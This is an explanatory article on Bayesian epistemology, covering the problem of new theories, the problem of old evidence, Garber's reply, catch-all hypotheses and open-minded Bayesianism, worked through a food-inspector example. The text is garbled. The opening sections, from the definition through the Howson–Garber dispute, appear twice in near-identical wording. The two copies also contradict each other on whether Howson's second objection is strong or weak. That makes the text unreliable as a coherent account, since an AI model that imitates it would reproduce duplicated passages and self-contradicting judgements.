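# The problem of new theories: Bayesian credence in hypotheses nobody has yet conceived

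## What is the problem of new theories, and how does it differ from the problem of old evidence?

The problem of new theories is a difficulty in Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that represents beliefs as probabilities and asks how a rational person should revise them. Bayesians have a precise rule for learning from evidence but no comparable rule for when somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, so they have no settled answer to how strongly a person should believe it at the outset. The philosopher of science Clark Glymour raised the problem in 1980 alongside the better-known problem of old evidence, and John Earman took it up again in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). The two problems are separable, but they tend to arise together because scientists often invent theories to explain facts they already have, and many later writers used the name "problem of old evidence" for both.

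A credence is a degree of belief, which Bayesians represent as a number between 0 and 1. A person's credences range over a possibility space, the set of possibilities that the person distinguishes. If several hypotheses exclude one another and between them cover the whole space, the credences in them must sum to 1. The credence in a hypothesis H before a piece of evidence E comes in is the prior, P(H), and the credence afterwards is the posterior. Conditionalization is the rule that connects them: on learning E, the new credence in H should equal the old conditional credence P(H|E), which Bayes' theorem gives as

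P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(E|H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, pictures the rule as an operation on a rectangle with an area of 1. Someone thinks the odds are about even that their roommate went shopping, then opens the fridge and sees pears. They cut away the part of the rectangle where there are no pears and stretch the rest until its area is 1 again, which raises their credence that the roommate shopped to about 0.8. But suppose the pears still have leaves and no stickers, and it occurs to the person for the first time that their friend Nina, who grows pears, may have made a surprise visit. Cutting and stretching the old rectangle can't create a region for this new possibility.

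Bayesian theory developed around an idealization that leaves out such cases. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage built his decision theory for a person who surveys every possibility in advance and then decides once. He knew that nobody lives like this, and he treated everyday choices as "small worlds", each complete in itself. Aronowitz observes that the problem arises when a person moves from one small world to another.

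### The food inspector

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give a simple numerical example. A food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against food poisoning. She orders five dishes and tests each for a dangerous strain of *Salmonella*, using strips she assumes are perfectly reliable. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the restaurant takes the precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes test positive.

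Five positives have a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is careless. If the inspector began with even credences, conditionalizing gives her odds of 3.2 million to 1 that the kitchen is careless. This Bayesian reasoning is correct, but the result is a little absurd, because five infected dishes out of five would be very unlikely even in a careless kitchen. The inspector begins to wonder whether her test strips were contaminated before she arrived, which would make every test positive regardless of the food.

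One natural approach is for her to work out what she would now believe if she had considered the strip hypothesis from the start. Its likelihood is 1, since contaminated strips guarantee five positives, but she has to make up its prior. The table shows the outcome for two possible priors, 0.001 and 0.0001, with the remaining credence split evenly between the two kitchens. The hypotheses are mutually exclusive because both kitchen hypotheses include the assumption that the strips are sound.

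| Hypothesis | Probability of five positives | Posterior before she thinks of the strips | Posterior if the strips' prior is 0.001 | Posterior if the strips' prior is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen, sound strips | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000003 | 0.00000004 | 0.0000002 |
| Careless kitchen, sound strips | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | none | 0.86 | 0.38 |

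If the inspector's prior for bad strips is one in a thousand, she should now be fairly confident that they are bad, but if it is one in ten thousand, she should still think the kitchen is more likely to blame. The break-even point is about one in 6,250, and few people could say whether their own prior for a bad box of strips is above or below that. Wenmackers and Romeijn work the case with equal priors for all three hypotheses, which makes contaminated strips 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen. Conditionalization gives no reason to prefer their choice to the two priors in the table, because it only converts priors into posteriors, and the inspector has no prior for bad strips.

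Treating her sudden thought as more evidence doesn't help either. To conditionalize on it, she would need to have had a prior credence that the strips were contaminated, given that she would think of that possibility, and she couldn't have had that credence without having already thought of it.

### How much credence, and from where?

Earman describes the arrival of a new theory as a redistribution of probability. Before anyone formulates the theory, it has no credence. Credences must sum to 1, so any credence the new theory receives must come from elsewhere. Conditionalization cannot make this transfer, because it only rules out possibilities and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that if we represent the unformulated theory in the old possibility space, its probability there is zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero.

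The inspector has to decide how much credence to give contaminated strips and which of her earlier beliefs to take it from. The table shows how much the result depends on the first choice. In the table, her credences in the two kitchen hypotheses shrink by the same factor, so the odds between them stay at 3.2 million to 1. Reverse Bayesianism, a rule for newly noticed possibilities, requires this pattern in general. A more cautious inspector might have reserved some credence for "something I haven't thought of" (a catch-all hypothesis) and could take the new hypothesis's credence from that reserve.

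The answer also depends on what counts as an old belief. Suppose she asks only whether the kitchen is careful, whatever the state of the strips. If the strips are contaminated, their results carry no information about the kitchen, and she is back at even odds on that question. With the higher of the two priors, her overall credence in a careful kitchen rises from about three in ten million to 0.43, even though no dish has changed and she has repeated no tests.

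Earman distinguishes milder from more radical cases. In the mild kind, the new theory spells out a possibility that was already in the space but that people had missed, because nobody sees all the logical consequences of what they believe. In the radical kind, "the space of possibilities is itself significantly altered." Test strips are near the mild end. Cases toward the radical end include scientific revolutions as described by the historian Thomas Kuhn, who contrasted them with the "normal science" done inside an accepted framework.

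Earman rejects the idea of saving the Bayesian account by confining it to normal science. If every transfer of credence to a newly formulated theory counts as a revolution, then in his words "such revolutions occur with monotonous frequency", and a theory of reasoning that has to stop at each of them would hardly ever apply.

A Bayesian can also reply that an ideal reasoner would have every possible theory in view from the start, and so would never meet a new one. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, thought this defence was beside the point. Bayesian confirmation theory is supposed to explain how scientists argue, on the assumption that good scientists are roughly ideal Bayesians, at least about science. But scientists do meet new theories, so if ideal Bayesians never do, the assumption fails where the explanation needs it. This objection seems right about explaining science. Someone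 who wants only a standard of perfect rationality can keep the defence, but that standard gives the inspector no advice.

### Old evidence and the orbit of Mercury

Glymour's other complaint concerns facts that everybody knew before the theory came along. On the usual Bayesian definition, E confirms H if learning E raises the credence in H, that is, if P(H|E) is greater than P(H). Suppose, though, that E is already certain when H appears, so that P(E) = 1. Then P(E|H) is 1 as well, and Bayes' theorem reduces to

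P(H|E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H).

The evidence makes no difference, and by the definition it confirms nothing.

The history of physics has many apparent counterexamples, and the standard one is the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, advances slightly faster than Newtonian gravitation allows. Urbain Le Verrier computed the excess in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity yields an excess of 43 seconds of arc per century, within the observed range of 45 plus or minus 5. He wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations. Other physicists also found the argument very forceful, and Glymour conjectures that without it the British would not have mounted their eclipse expedition of 1919. Yet astronomers had known about the excess long before 1915, so on the Bayesian definition it could not have supported Einstein's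 theory.

Saying that nobody is ever quite certain of an observation does very little to solve the problem of old evidence. If a theory H entails the evidence E, then P(H|E) = P(H)/P(E), so when the credence in the evidence is already 0.99, learning it raises a theory's credence from 0.2 to only about 0.202.

### Replies to the problem of old evidence

According to the most influential reply, what Einstein learned in 1915 was that his theory entails the figure already known for Mercury's orbit. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey both developed this idea in 1983. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* traces the problem to the assumption that a rational agent is logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth. The usual axioms impose this assumption by giving every logical truth a probability of 1. Garber finds the demand absurd. He remarks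 that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

So he allows credences below 1 in statements of the form "H entails E", and a scientist can then conditionalize on discovering that such a statement is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in relativity before anyone has done the derivation. The physicist thinks relativity is 60% likely to entail Mercury's excess if the theory is true, and 20% likely if it is false. The physicist already knows Mercury's orbit, but learning that relativity entails the excess raises the credence in relativity to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or about 0.43.

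Colin Howson raises two objections to this reply. Garber treats "H entails E" as a single unanalysed sentence, whose inner structure the probability function ignores, so that an agent can doubt a logical truth without breaking the probability axioms. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson (2017) takes up a complaint by Ellery Eells and calls this selective blindness, because the agent's credences are coherent only if the sentence's meaning is ignored. His second objection is that Garber's account misidentifies the evidence. Physicists from Einstein onwards have said that Mercury's motion confirmed relativity, but on Garber's account a mathematical derivation confirmed it instead. Howson grants that the derivation raised confidence in the theory but denies that this makes it the evidence. This second objection seems the stronger to me only if confirming a theory is different from causing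 belief in it, since Garber was trying to explain a change in Einstein's credence, and the derivation was plainly what was new.

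## What is the problem of new theories, and how does it differ from the problem of old evidence?

The problem of new theories is a difficulty in Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that represents beliefs as probabilities and asks how a rational person should revise them. Bayesians have a precise rule for learning from evidence but no comparable rule for when somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, so they have no settled answer to how strongly a person should believe it at the outset. The philosopher of science Clark Glymour raised the problem in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980), alongside the better-known problem of old evidence, and John Earman took it up again in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). The two problems are separable, but they tend to arise together because scientists often invent theories to account for facts they already have, and many later writers called both "the problem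 of old evidence".

A credence is a degree of belief, which Bayesians represent as a number between 0 and 1. A person's credences range over a possibility space, the set of possibilities that the person distinguishes. If several hypotheses exclude one another and between them cover the whole space, the credences in them must sum to 1. The credence in a hypothesis H before a piece of evidence E comes in is the prior, P(H), and the credence afterwards is the posterior. Conditionalization is the rule that connects them: on learning E, the new credence in H should equal the old conditional credence P(H|E), which Bayes' theorem gives as

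P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(E|H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

In *The Problem of New Theories*, Aronowitz pictures the rule as an operation on a rectangle with an area of 1. Suppose someone thinks the odds are about even that a roommate went shopping, then opens the fridge and sees pears. The rule cuts away the part of the rectangle where there are no pears and stretches the rest until its area is 1 again, which raises the credence that the roommate shopped to about 0.8. But suppose the pears still have leaves and no stickers, and the person thinks for the first time that Nina, a friend who grows pears, may have made a surprise visit. Cutting and stretching the old rectangle can't create a region for that possibility.

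Bayesian theory developed around an idealization that leaves out such cases. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage built his decision theory for a person who surveys every possibility in advance and then decides once. He knew that nobody lives like this, and he treated everyday choices as "small worlds", each complete in itself. Aronowitz observes that the problem arises when a person moves from one small world to another.

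### The food inspector

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give a simple numerical example. A food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against food poisoning. She orders five dishes and tests each for a dangerous strain of *Salmonella*, using strips she assumes are perfectly reliable. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the restaurant takes the precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive.

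Five positives have a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and of 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is careless. If the inspector began with even credences, conditionalizing gives her odds of 3.2 million to 1 that the kitchen is careless. This is faultless Bayesian reasoning, but it is also a little absurd, because five infected dishes out of five would be very unlikely even in a careless kitchen. The inspector begins to wonder whether her strips were contaminated, which would make every test come out positive whatever was on the plate.

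A natural way for her to decide what to believe now is to work out what her credences would be if she had considered the strip hypothesis from the start. Its likelihood is 1, since contaminated strips guarantee five positives, but she has to make up its prior. The table shows the resulting credences for two candidate priors, 0.001 and 0.0001, with the remaining prior credence split evenly between the two kitchen hypotheses. The three hypotheses are mutually exclusive because both kitchen hypotheses assume the strips are sound.

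| Hypothesis | Probability of five positives | Posterior before she thinks of the strips | Posterior if the strips' prior is 0.001 | Posterior if the strips' prior is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen, sound strips | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000003 | 0.00000004 | 0.0000002 |
| Careless kitchen, sound strips | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | none | 0.86 | 0.38 |

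With a prior of one in a thousand for contaminated strips, the inspector should be fairly confident that her strips are bad. With one in ten thousand, she should still think a careless kitchen more likely. The two explanations are equally likely at a prior of about one in 6,250, and few people could say whether their suspicion of a box of test strips is above or below that. Wenmackers and Romeijn give all three hypotheses equal priors, which makes contaminated strips 3,125 times as likely as the careless kitchen. Conditionalization doesn't favour their choice over the two in the table, because it only converts priors into posteriors and the inspector has no prior for the new hypothesis.

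She also can't treat her sudden thought as evidence and conditionalize on it. To do so, she would need a prior credence that the strips are contaminated given that she comes to think of this possibility, and she couldn't have that credence without having already thought of it.

### How much credence, and from where?

Earman describes the arrival of a new theory as a redistribution of probability. Before anybody formulates the theory, it has no credence. Credences must sum to 1, so any credence the new theory receives must come from other hypotheses. Conditionalization cannot make this transfer because it only rules out possibilities and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that if the unformulated theory is represented in the old possibility space, its probability there is zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood still gives zero.

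The inspector now has to decide how much credence to give contaminated strips and which of her earlier beliefs should lose credence as a result. The table shows how much depends on the first decision. In the table, her credences in the two kitchen hypotheses shrink by the same factor, so the odds between them stay at 3.2 million to 1. A rule called reverse Bayesianism requires this pattern in general. A more cautious inspector might have reserved some credence for "something I haven't thought of" (a catch-all hypothesis) and could take the credence for the new idea from that reserve.

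Much depends on what counts as an old belief. Suppose she asks whether the kitchen is careful, regardless of whether the strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips provide no information about the kitchen, so if they explain the results, she returns to even odds that it is careful. With the higher of the two priors, her overall credence in a careful kitchen then rises from about three in ten million to 0.43, though she has tested no more dishes.

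Earman distinguishes milder cases from more radical ones. In a milder case, the new theory spells out a possibility that was in the space all along but that people had missed, because nobody sees all the logical consequences of what they believe. In a more radical case, "the space of possibilities is itself significantly altered." The obvious candidates are scientific revolutions in the sense of the historian Thomas Kuhn, who contrasted them with "normal science", the work that scientists do inside a framework they all accept. Earman rejects the idea of saving the Bayesian account by confining it to normal science. If every transfer of credence to a newly formulated theory counts as a revolution, then "such revolutions occur with monotonous frequency", and a theory of reasoning that has to stop at each of them would hardly ever apply.

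A Bayesian can also reply that an ideal reasoner would know every possible theory from the start and so would never meet a new one. Glymour thought this irrelevant, because Bayesians offer their theory as an explanation of how scientists argue, on the assumption that good scientists are roughly ideal Bayesians, at least about science. Scientists do meet new theories, so if ideal Bayesians never do, the assumption fails in the very cases the explanation needs to cover. Someone who wants only a standard of perfect rationality can keep this defence, but that standard gives the inspector no advice.

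### Old evidence and the orbit of Mercury

Glymour's other complaint concerns facts that everybody knew before the theory came along. On the usual Bayesian definition, E confirms H if P(H|E) is greater than P(H). Suppose, though, that E is already certain when H appears, so that P(E) = 1. Then P(E|H) is 1 as well, and Bayes' theorem reduces to

P(H|E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H).

The evidence makes no difference, and by the definition it confirms nothing.

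The history of physics has many apparent counterexamples, and the standard one is the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, advances slightly faster than Newtonian gravitation allows. Urbain Le Verrier computed the excess in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity yields an excess of 43 seconds of arc per century, within the observed range of 45 plus or minus 5. The discovery gave him heart palpitations (Howson 2017, *Putting on the Garber Style?*). Other physicists also found the argument very forceful, and Glymour conjectures that without it the British would not have mounted their eclipse expedition of 1919. Yet astronomers had known of the excess for decades, so on the Bayesian definition it could not have supported Einstein's theory.

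Pointing out that nobody is ever quite certain of an observation does little to solve the problem of old evidence. If a theory entails the evidence, then P(H|E) = P(H)/P(E), so when credence in the evidence is already 0.99, conditioning on it raises a theory's probability only from 0.2 to about 0.202.

### Replies to the problem of old evidence

According to the most influential reply, what Einstein learned in 1915 was that his theory entails the already known figure for the orbit. Garber developed this idea in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), and Richard Jeffrey took a similar line in the same volume. Garber traces the problem to the assumption that a rational agent is logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth. The usual axioms impose this assumption by giving every logical truth a probability of 1. He finds the demand absurd,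 because not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

So he allows credences below 1 in statements of the form "H entails E", which lets a scientist conditionalize on learning that such a statement is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in relativity before anyone has derived Mercury's excess from it. The physicist thinks this entailment is 60% likely to hold if relativity is true and 20% likely if it is false. When the derivation succeeds, the physicist's credence in relativity rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or about 0.43.

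Garber has to treat "H entails E" as a single unanalysed sentence so that an agent can doubt a logical truth without breaking the probability axioms. Howson, building on a complaint by Ellery Eells, calls this selective blindness, because the agent's credences are coherent only if the sentence's meaning is ignored. He also thinks Garber misidentifies the evidence. Physicists from Einstein onwards have held that Mercury's motion confirmed relativity, but on Garber's account the confirmation came from a mathematical derivation. Howson grants that the derivation caused the rise in confidence but denies that this made it the evidence. This objection is weaker than he suggests, since Garber set out to explain why Einstein's confidence actually rose, and the derivation was what was new. Garber treats it as a separate question whether a long-familiar fact still counts as good evidence for a theory.

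Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015) extended Garber's solution to explanations that need not be deductive. They use two statements, that H satisfactorily explains E and that H's nearest competitor does. If an agent's credences meet four conditions that Hartmann and Fitelson regard as plausible, learning that H satisfactorily explains E raises the agent's credence in H, whatever the value of P(E). Howson objects that the old difficulty returns, because an agent's background knowledge normally includes the standards for a good explanation. That knowledge already settles whether H meets them, and a coherent agent cannot be unsure of what it entails. Kinney (2019) accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument but finds the extension either unsound or poorly motivated, depending on the kind of explanation.

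Another reply is to consider how the evidence would have changed credence in the theory if it had been new. To judge whether two heads in three tosses support a coin's fairness, we use the probability that outcome had before the tosses. Similarly, one might use the credence that physicists would have had in Mercury's excess if they had not known of it. Garber accepts this as an account of why familiar facts remain good evidence, but not of why Einstein changed his mind.

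Glymour doubts that the needed credence exists. Belief in the excess grew by stages. Simon Newcomb recalculated it around 1890 and got a substantially higher value than Le Verrier. Both men had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical error until Eric Doolittle confirmed it by another method in 1912. It is unclear which of these dates a physicist should go back to, and if the choice matters, most scientists cannot judge their own evidence, because they have not studied the history closely enough. Howson considers the proposal incoherent, since a subjective Bayesian's credences have to be the ones the agent really has, and an agent who knows E has a credence of 1 in it. He makes the same objection to Wenmackers and Romeijn. It also applies to the inspector's table, where the figures of 0.86 and 0.38 come from imagining that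 she was already thinking about the strips before the tests.

### Why the problem of new theories comes first

All these replies start from a theory that already has a credence. Garber's physicist had a credence of 0.2 in relativity before the derivation began. Hartmann and Fitelson prove that a conditional credence in H exceeds P(H), so P(H) must already be defined. Counterfactual credences change the probability of the evidence but do not supply the theory's prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn make the same point about Jan Sprenger's solution, whose theorems assume that the theory, the evidence and the relation between them are all in the domain of the probability function. The theorems do not explain how the theory got into that domain. Glymour's equation, P(H|E) = P(H), also requires H to have a prior.

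Howson's own solution is an objective Bayesianism in which a probability measures how plausible a claim is relative to specified information. That information can exclude Mercury's excess precession even though everybody knows about it. Climenhaga similarly argues that epistemic probabilities are degrees of support rather than anyone's degrees of belief. On this reading, Mercury's excess precession is practically certain given relativity and extremely improbable given classical physics, so it strongly confirms relativity, as physicists always said.

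But the calculation still needs a prior for relativity. Howson bases one on the theory's simplicity and the opinion of leading physicists, and argues that its exact value hardly matters as long as it isn't negligible. He concedes that a small enough prior would cancel any likelihood, which is the same problem the inspector faced. To work out how probable the excess would be if relativity were false, he considers only classical physics, which he treats as the only serious rival of the day, so he gives no weight to rivals that nobody had thought of.

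Each problem can also occur without the other. If the inspector had thought of contaminated strips on her way to the restaurant, she would have had no test results yet, but she would still have needed to assign the new hypothesis a credence. Conversely, someone may prove that a theory that has had a modest credence for years accounts for a familiar anomaly. This adds no new theory to the possibility space, so Garber's method is at least the right kind of tool.

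The logically omniscient reasoner whom Garber wanted to replace would not face the problem of old evidence. Such a reasoner sees at once which known facts a hypothesis entails, so the initial credence already takes them into account. Any support that Mercury's orbit gives relativity must then be included in the credence relativity receives when someone first thinks of it, and conditionalization does not supply that credence.

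## Can a catch-all hypothesis reserve credence for theories nobody has conceived?

Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, proposed the catch-all hypothesis in his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*. A scientist weighing several theories can keep some credence in reserve by adding one more hypothesis, which asserts only that all the others are false. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, were choosing between a wave theory and a particle theory of light. Both might have been false, so a complete list needed the catch-all as a third entry.

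No list of definite theories is sure to be complete. In *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), a reprint of a 1962 exchange with Savage, Barnard denies that anyone can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

Shimony accepted that credences are subjective but wanted to temper them with constraints. The main one, which he states in *Vindication*, a reply to his critic Paul Teller, is that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation. The catch-all extends the same open-mindedness to hypotheses that nobody has proposed yet. But Shimony declined to give it a numerical prior. Scientists can judge a definite theory by its simplicity or its fit with accepted laws, but the catch-all has no content to judge. He held that probability calculations apply within the local universe of discourse that each investigation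 marks out. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), reports that Shimony favoured a fairly high prior for the catch-all, because science is hard and the successful theory has often been one that nobody had yet conceived. This is compatible with his refusal to assign a numerical prior if he never meant "fairly high" as a number.

### Shaving off

A catch-all provides the credence for a new theory. Suppose theories A and B each have a credence of 0.3 and the catch-all, "neither A nor B", has 0.4. When somebody formulates theory C, the catch-all divides into C and a smaller catch-all, "none of A, B and C". C takes part of the 0.4, the new catch-all keeps the rest, and A and B stay at 0.3. Earman calls this shaving off and compares the catch-all to a well from which unborn theories will draw their initial probabilities.

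The table continues the example on the assumption that each new theory takes half of what the catch-all has left.

| New theory | Catch-all before | Prior of the new theory | Catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Tenth | 0.00078 | 0.00039 | 0.00039 |

Earman's first objection is that later theories get ever smaller priors, until a new one stands "not much of a fighting chance". To match theory A's credence, the tenth theory in the table needs evidence that is 768 times as probable on it as on A, simply because it was proposed late. Giving each new theory a different share of the catch-all would slow the decline but not stop it, since all the new theories together can never receive more than 0.4. The shrinking priors also conflict with Shimony's own constraint, because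 the tenth theory may be as serious a proposal as the first.

Evidence could in principle restore the catch-all's credence. If A and B predict badly, credence should shift from them to the catch-all, but calculating how much requires a likelihood for the catch-all.

Earman also objects that shaving off misdescribes scientific revolutions. It works well enough when the new hypothesis is of a familiar kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors can take out of the old catch-all and add to their list of possible causes of a patient's symptoms. But if a radically new theory changes the concepts in which scientists stated the old hypotheses, it is doubtful that the theory was ever part of the old catch-all. Shaving off also leaves credence in the older theories unchanged, whereas a strong new rival often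 makes scientists less confident in the theory it challenges.

### How probable is the evidence if some unknown theory is true?

The posterior of every known theory depends on P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. This is an average over all the hypotheses on the list, weighted by their priors, so it includes the probability of E if the catch-all is true. Salmon argues that nobody can estimate that probability, because doing so would require guessing the future history of science. The catch-all is equivalent to a disjunction of all the theories that scientists are not considering, including brilliant ones from future centuries. Some of those theories entail E and so give it a probability of 1, but this doesn't settle how probable E is given the whole disjunction.

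In the food inspector's case, the conclusion she draws from five positive tests depends heavily on this number. Suppose she had reserved 1% of her credence for a catch-all and split the rest evenly between the careful and the careless kitchen. If five positives have a probability of 0.0001 on the catch-all, her posterior for a careless kitchen is 0.99. If they have a probability of 0.01, it is 0.61, and if the catch-all makes them certain, it is below 0.02. She has very little basis for choosing among these three likelihoods.

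A catch-all can do harm even when its prior is very small. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show this in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, using an urn that holds 10¹⁵ balls. Coin tosses decide which of 26 theories is true of its contents. Theory A has a prior of about 0.5, theory B about 0.25, and so on down to theory Z, with about 1.5 in a hundred million. Under each of the first 25 theories, one ball is marked Z and the rest bear that theory's letter. Under theory Z, all the balls are marked Z. Someone draws a ball marked Z.

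Theory Z is now almost certain, and credence in theory A should fall from 0.5 to less than one in a million. But suppose someone had simplified the calculation by leaving out theories X, Y and Z, which together have a prior of about one in ten million. The remaining theories all make a Z ball equally improbable, so this person's credence in A would stay at 0.5.

Fitelson and Thomason give a more vivid case, in which nobody has bothered to mention the neglected theory. The credence that the Earth is roughly a sphere starts at 0.999999, and then every photograph from space shows a tetrahedron. If the prior for a tetrahedral Earth is one in ten million, the credence in a sphere should drop to about 0.001. A calculation that omits the tetrahedral hypothesis gives 0.99999.

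They conclude that a Bayesian may ignore unconceived theories only if it is certain that no unknown theory makes the evidence very probable, or if at least one known theory already makes it reasonably probable. The inspector is in neither position, since her results are improbable even for a careless kitchen. Salmon describes a similar historical case. In 1831 the optician David Brewster pointed to dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory, which Brewster favoured, could explain why a gas would block light of one wavelength but let nearby wavelengths through. Salmon remarks that in hindsight the catch-all was looking very strong, because the explanation turned out to lie in the structure of atoms.

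Fitelson and Thomason's conditions are useful as a warning sign, because a scientist can notice that all the known theories fit badly without knowing what would fit better. But the conditions don't determine how much credence to move.

Salmon's own way round the difficulty is to stop asking for the posterior of a single theory. He follows Kuhn in thinking that scientists always choose between rivals, and for two rivals Bayes' theorem gives

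P(T₁|E) / P(T₂|E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E|T₁) / P(E|T₂)].

P(E) appears in the posterior of both theories, so it cancels from their ratio, along with the likelihood of the catch-all. Salmon acknowledges that the formula yields only comparisons. It can rank today's theories by their present merits, but it can't estimate the chance that any of them will survive into a completed science. The inspector can still work out that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as likely as a careful one. To decide whether to close the restaurant, however, she needs to know how likely it is that the kitchen is careless, and the ratio would be the same even if her strips were almost certainly bad.

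### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn turn this comparative approach into a general framework they call open-minded Bayesianism. They identify a hypothesis with the probabilities it gives to the possible evidence. The careful-kitchen hypothesis, for instance, is a probability function on which each dish has a 1% chance of testing positive. The inspector's catch-all consists of every probability function that could be defined over her test results, except those belonging to her explicit hypotheses. It contains a function on which every strip turns positive, another on which half do, and others on which the positives come in runs. Nobody has weighted these functions against one another, so the catch-all gives no single probability for five positives.

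The framework comes in two versions. In vocal open-minded Bayesianism, the inspector writes τ for the prior of the catch-all and x for its likelihood, but gives neither symbol a value. Each kitchen hypothesis starts at (1 − τ)/2, and the probability of five positives is

P(E) = (1 − τ) × 0.00016 + τx.

She can't evaluate this or the posterior of either kitchen hypothesis, though the ratio of those two posteriors is unaffected. When she thinks of the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, she gives it a retroactive prior and conditionalizes on the five positives. The inspector's table is based on this calculation.

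In silent open-minded Bayesianism, she doesn't mention the catch-all, even symbolically. All her credences are conditional on the assumption that the truth is among her explicit hypotheses. Thinking of the strips lengthens the list and so changes the assumption. For this step Wenmackers and Romeijn add a second update rule alongside conditionalization. If the new hypothesis receives a credence of p within the longer list, then

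new credence in an old hypothesis = (1 − p) × its previous credence.

With p at 0.86, this gives the careless kitchen 0.14, as in the table. The rule preserves the ratios between the old hypotheses, but it does not determine p. In the vocal version, p follows from the retroactive prior and the old test results. In the silent version, the inspector may choose p herself, and Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that it is then unclear whether the five positives had any influence. They recommend that she stay silent while her list of hypotheses is stable, as in normal science, and become vocal when it changes.

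Wenmackers and Romeijn argue that Earman's complaint about shrinking priors does not apply to their model. The catch-all's prior, τ, has no definite value, so nobody can say that it is being used up, and a humble scientist can think of it as extremely close to 1. They concede that the complaint returns as soon as anyone gives τ a value. This seems to answer the complaint for a scientist who only compares theories. It helps much less when someone has to act, because acting on a theory usually requires an absolute credence, and they accept that their model deals only in conditional ones.

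They claim less about revolutions. Their set of probability functions presupposes a fixed range of possible observations, and they acknowledge that a theory which changes that range would require a more radical revision. They also treat a hypothesis as nothing more than its empirical predictions. Aronowitz traces Glymour's dissatisfaction with Bayesianism to this treatment of theories, because Glymour thinks relativity explains its consequences, whereas a complete table of them would not. The framework would count two theories with identical predictions but different explanations as one hypothesis, so it could not represent the step from one to the other.

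### How large should the reserve be?

History may show whether the catch-all deserves a large or small share of credence, even without an exact figure. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues for a large share in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford claims that, in fundamental science, they have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of the day supported about equally well and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

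One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the corresponding parts of the offspring. On this theory the parent's features help to cause the child's. Alternatively, hereditary material passed down the generations could be the common cause of both. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered explanations of this type and had trouble understanding one when his cousin Francis Galton put it to him. Both accounts fit the family resemblances Darwin was trying to explain.

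Critics reply that past scientists are a poor guide to present ones, who are far more numerous and search more systematically. Stanford answers that modern funding and peer review may make science more conservative about fundamental alternatives. Others point out that discarded theories often contained parts that survive in their successors, so the earlier scientists were not simply wrong. Stanford calls this a pyrrhic victory, because only later scientists can tell which parts deserved belief. His answer has some force here, since a person setting a credence today can't consult later scientists. However, his history lists striking failures without counting the occasions on which scientists did think of the right theory, so it supports a substantial catch-all in fundamental science but no particular number.

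Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015) that a failed search for alternatives to a theory can be evidence for it. They treat the number of satisfactory alternatives as unknown. If there are few, the theory is more likely to be right, and scientists are more likely to search without finding any. A failed search is therefore evidence that there are few alternatives, and indirectly evidence for the theory. The proof assumes that the search bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives, and that the agent isn't already certain that this number is infinite.

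Suppose, with invented figures, that the theory is equally likely to have few or many alternatives. It has a 60% chance of being right if there are few and a 10% chance if there are many, so its overall chance is 35%. Scientists who search for an alternative fail to find one 80% of the time if there are few and 40% of the time if there are many. After a failed search, credence in the theory rises from 35% to 43%.

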